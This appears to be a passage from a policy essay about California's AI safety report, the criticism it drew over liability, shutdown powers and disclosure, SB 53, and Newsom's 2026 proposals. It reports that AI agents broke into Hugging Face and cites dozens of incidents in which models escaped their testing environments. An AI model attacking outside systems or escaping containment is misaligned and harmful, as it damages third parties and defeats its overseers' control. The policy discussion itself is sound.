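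By then Newsom had gone well beyond SB 53. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and in August the company asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that on 18 September he ordered state agencies to draw up new rules, including a version of the "kill switch" from the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. He also told them to speed up the implementation of two new laws on AI auditors. One creates a voluntary system of state-approved auditors and the other a compulsory register of auditors, but neither requires developers to hire an auditor.

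The resulting proposals came out on 18 November. They would have the state set baseline safety standards for AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting a model down. The state could cap recursive self-improvement and, in an emergency, order an immediate shutdown. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) justifies the proposals by citing dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments. None of the four outside experts who advised on the proposals had led the 2025 report, though one, Gillian Hadfield, had reviewed its draft.

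Two days earlier, California's attorney general had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His main claims rest on general laws about unfair competition and public nuisance. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) quotes a legal fellow at the Center for Democracy and Technology who called the arguments "novel" and "untested". This is close to what Bommasani and colleagues had predicted from the Morris case, that without specific rules, courts would have to deal with the harm after it happened.

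The November proposals are recommendations, and the legislature would have to enact most of them. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly when he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). But California bills usually take effect the following January, and Moses notes that a faster start would need a two-thirds vote or some special route. Moses also expects federal resistance to any binding safety standard.

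Newsom calls the plan a template for federal rules, which matter more for the stricter powers than they did for SB 53. A developer can publish one safety framework for all fifty states, but if states set contradictory standards for the models themselves, no single model could meet them all. If California ordered a company to shut a model down entirely, customers in the other forty-nine states would lose it too.

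## What critics said, and how far he answered them

In 2025, some critics said the report lacked binding rules of the kind Newsom proposed in November 2026, while others worried that it would lead to too many rules. The working group received more than 60 submissions on its draft, at least a quarter each from academia, industry and civil society. Bommasani and colleagues summarize the criticism in the final report without naming anyone, so linking a particular letter to a particular change usually takes some guesswork.

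Cuéllar is not known to have replied personally to any critic, though some addressed their letters to him and his co-leads. The group replied by revising the text, and Singer spoke to reporters. On many of the criticisms, the final report says only that the group "maintains different views".

### "Wait and see"

Jonathan Mehta Stein, chair of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told CalMatters that the draft mainly urged California to wait and see. His advocacy group had co-sponsored three bills to protect voters from AI. He thought the draft gave lawmakers little direction and could slow bills against harms that were already well documented. He added that other states would set the terms if California held back.

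This complaint is unfair on disclosure, where the draft advised early action, but fairer on known harms. Bommasani and colleagues, following the international report on AI safety, separate risks with established evidence, such as scams, sexual deepfakes and bias, from risks with growing evidence, such as help with biological attacks. The dilemma about acting on thin evidence applies mainly to the second group, since it doesn't take a new reporting system to find out whether scammers use AI.

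In the final report, the group answers that Newsom asked about frontier models and that it did not try to cover every misuse of AI. That is a reasonable reading of the assignment. But about 30 AI bills were before the legislature that spring, and a lawmaker who wanted to delay one could cite a governor's panel that had asked for more evidence.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had endorsed SB 1047, made a milder complaint. He wanted the group to say what companies should do and which regulations should pass, but he told CalMatters that the draft "seems like progress". The final report still endorsed no bill, and Pasadena Now said its recommendations mirrored the draft's. The group did add evidence of risk, including Google's report that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Singer told CalMatters that the new findings did not indicate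 an immediate risk but showed how fast the technology was moving. If anything, these findings make Kokotajlo's request for specifics more pressing.

Other safety advocates were happier, as Bloomberg Law's *AI Safety Advocates Split on Governor Newsom Panel's Report* (2025) described. Encode (2025), a youth-led group that had sponsored SB 1047, applauded the draft and noted that its support for outside audits and whistleblower protection matched key provisions of the vetoed bill. Koji Flynn-Do of the Secure AI Project, another supporter of SB 1047, saw "something for people on both sides". The lack of specifics probably broadened the report's appeal. It also left room for bill sponsors to supply the details, and Encode and the Secure AI Project both went on to sponsor SB 53.

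### Liability

In June Stein returned to the subject with David Evan Harris, a Berkeley scholar who had reviewed the draft for the working group. In *California Governor's Report Sidesteps AI Liability* (2025), they objected that the final report had no substantive discussion of when AI companies should pay for harm their products cause. SB 1047 would have made developers liable for mass casualties or for damage above $500 million. Stein and Harris feared that lawmakers would now expect Newsom to veto any similar bill.

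They also likened Newsom's decision to commission a report to the delaying tactics of tobacco and fossil fuel companies. They offer little evidence about his motives, though they note that the report arrived more than halfway through the legislative year.

In April, the working group had received a more detailed argument for liability from Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. Their argument began with the draft's suggestion that incentives to buy insurance could push companies to put public safety first. A company insures against what it might have to pay, so if the law never makes it pay, it has nothing to insure. If the state requires insurance anyway, the premiums will reflect expected payouts rather than expected harm.

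Weil and Arnold think liability suits a technology whose dangers experts dispute, because lawmakers don't have to agree in advance on how large a risk is or which precautions would work. The company chooses its own precautions and pays if harm occurs, so a developer that is right that its model is safe pays little.

Weil and Arnold also drew a different lesson from the energy industry. They point out that climate science has been reasonably clear for decades, and that this has not been enough to change what fossil fuel companies do. A carbon price would have made those companies bear the cost. Nobody can measure AI risk well enough to tax it in advance, so Weil and Arnold see liability after the fact as the nearest equivalent. In *California's AI Working Group Report is good*, the Transparency Coalition also asked for product liability, with limits for developers that take due care. It expected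 large developers to respond by testing more and building smaller, safer models.

The group answered little of the criticism. It kept the draft's line on insurance unchanged, along with the claim that third-party assessment could have "realigned incentives" in the energy industry. Weil and Arnold had also warned against shielding AI companies from lawsuits in return for disclosure and outside checks. The final report clarifies that its safe harbor is for outside researchers, but it takes no position on whether developers should get one too.

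The report's own history of tobacco supports the critics here. Bommasani and colleagues treat lawsuits mainly as a cost that open companies can avoid. Yet they also recount that litigation finally exposed the tobacco companies' research, and that a 1998 settlement cost the industry an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over 25 years. A catastrophe could cost more than the company responsible is able to pay. That is a good reason not to rely on liability alone, but it doesn't explain why the report says so little about it.

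### Singer on the shutdown requirement

Singer told TIME that the report "steers clear" of SB 1047's more divisive provisions, such as the shutdown requirement. Only "steers clear" is a direct quotation, so "divisive" may be the magazine's description. His remark would have reassured people who feared a second SB 1047, but it gave no argument against a shutdown requirement. The report gives no such argument either, and it never discusses whether such a requirement would work.

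SB 53 also left out the shutdown requirement. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, an earlier version of the bill addressed shutdowns only through disclosure and did not require developers to keep the technical ability to shut a model down. Leaving the requirement out may have helped the bill pass, but the argument resumed when Newsom proposed shutdown powers in 2026.

### What industry groups wanted

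Industry's public reaction to the draft was mostly friendly. Megan Stokes of the Computer & Communications Industry Association told CalMatters that the working group had taken great care to survey existing laws and regulatory powers, which would help avoid duplicate rules. In *Newsom-Appointed Group Releases Draft Report on AI*, the Bay Area Council welcomed the draft while warning against "onerous and excessive regulations" and praising the veto of SB 1047. The Council praised the report's flexibility later, after the July panel.

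Anthropic, which hired Cuéllar the following year, supported the report's emphasis on transparency and said the government could improve transparency in a "light-touch way". It also acknowledged that no rule required frontier developers to have a safety policy, and that some therefore didn't have one.

The AI Alliance's *Feedback on the Draft Report by Joint California Policy Working Group* was more critical. The Alliance, a coalition that promotes open-source AI, wanted the group to explain why existing laws were not enough. It also objected to making developers responsible for how others use their models, because the business that deploys a model is in a better position to know whether it is summarizing a restaurant menu or a patient's symptoms.

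The final report partly meets these objections. It recommends using existing regulatory powers where possible and suggests collecting usage data from the platforms that host models, because developers of open models may not have it. The Alliance had also complained that the draft discussed open models only in the context of transparency. Bommasani and colleagues expanded that discussion but kept it in the transparency chapter, and they listed comments on the wider governance of open models as outside the report's scope.

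The public letter that objected most clearly to disclosure came from ACT | The App Association (2025), which represents small software businesses. It told Cuéllar and his co-leads that the focus on training data "may be excessive", because knowing what went into a model doesn't show how well it performs in a particular setting. ACT preferred tests under realistic conditions and was concerned about trade secrets. Parts of the letter read as if written for a medical regulator, since they refer to "the agency" and to companies that sell medical products.

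ACT is right that training data is a poor guide to performance. But the report also recommends disclosure for purposes that performance tests can't serve, such as finding out whether a developer had permission to use copyrighted work. The working group kept training data on its list. The letter did support some checks, including auditable algorithms and timely reports of adverse events.

None of these industry letters rejected outside testing outright. Organized opposition appeared once a bill proposed to impose duties. By September 2025 the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53, according to a later analysis for the California State Assembly. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and Stokes's association opposed it unless the legislature amended it further, even though the legislature had already weakened it. These groups' positions on the bill are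 a better guide to what they would accept than their comments on the draft.

Some of the unnamed commenters said the comparison with tobacco and oil was unfair, because AI companies already publish safety reports and invite outsiders to test their models. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a civil liberties group, answered that companies can abandon voluntary commitments when competition makes them expensive. It cited reports that Google was releasing models faster than the safety reports it had promised.

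### What changed between the draft and the final report

The Center for Democracy & Technology also warned about "transparency-washing", in which companies make easy, token disclosures from which the public learns little. It asked the group to tie each disclosure to a purpose and to consider the First Amendment, because courts had recently questioned some of California's transparency laws. The revised report does both. It says that disclosure should be "purposeful, actionable, and outcome-focused", and that courts are more likely to uphold requirements to disclose factual, uncontroversial information that is not too burdensome to provide.

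That legal advice may conflict with the Center's separate request that developers explain how they decide a model is safe enough to release. Their explanation would be among the most useful things to know, but because it is a judgment, it may be harder to defend in court than a list of test scores.

The Center made less progress on testing before release. It asked the group to consider how to encourage developers to give qualified outsiders early access. The final report acknowledges that evaluators struggle to get access but proposes no incentive for developers to grant it. The Center also noted that many small updates can add up to a very different model, and suggested reports at regular intervals, but the final report sets no schedule.

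The group expanded its discussion of whistleblower protection for people who are not employees. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, had asked for protection even when no law or company policy is broken, and the report's suggestion about good-faith reports is close to this. They also called compute thresholds an "excellent initial filter", while other commenters wanted the group to dismiss the thresholds more firmly. The group strengthened its criticism of relying on compute alone but did not rule it out.

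Another revision put more emphasis on starting with a narrow definition of adverse events. A narrow definition is easier for companies, but it fits badly with a proposal from the Greenlining Institute (2025), which campaigns for racial equity. Greenlining wanted consumers to report to a state database. If a chatbot gives a Black woman poor mental health advice, her report alone proves little, but many similar reports could reveal a gap in the training data. A narrow definition might exclude such reports before anyone could see the pattern. The final report supports voluntary reports from users but doesn't take up Greenlining's request for a private right of action, which would let consumers enforce their rights in court.

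### Whether learning without "artificial barriers" answers the critics

Cuéllar's stated aim, to learn how the technology behaves without setting artificial barriers, partly answers Stein. A law requiring companies to disclose information is a form of action, and the Center for Democracy & Technology argued that without one the evidence would arrive too slowly. But that aim leaves open a question from Stein and Harris to which Cuéllar has no known reply: "What constitutes enough harm to finally take action?"

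Cuéllar's aim is a better answer to companies that feared a ban or a long wait for approval, since nothing in the report would let the state block a release. It doesn't settle how much paperwork is reasonable. A copyright holder would probably consider it basic honesty for companies to have to disclose their training data, but ACT might well call that duty an artificial barrier.

SB 53 showed that the report did not lead California simply to wait. But Stein and Harris were right to worry about liability. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) note in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that SB 53, unlike SB 1047, does not focus on making companies liable for harm.

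Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 before the bill passed, although the company would have preferred a federal law. The endorsement is some evidence that a large developer could bear the burden of the bill's requirements, but it doesn't show much about small companies, which are exempt from the heavier duties.

The Hugging Face break-in in 2026 strengthened the critics' case. Much of the evidence behind California's move to stricter rules came from an actual attack, and Stein had wanted the state to act sooner. A defender of the report could reply that the approach worked as it should, since California started with disclosure and tightened its rules as the evidence grew.
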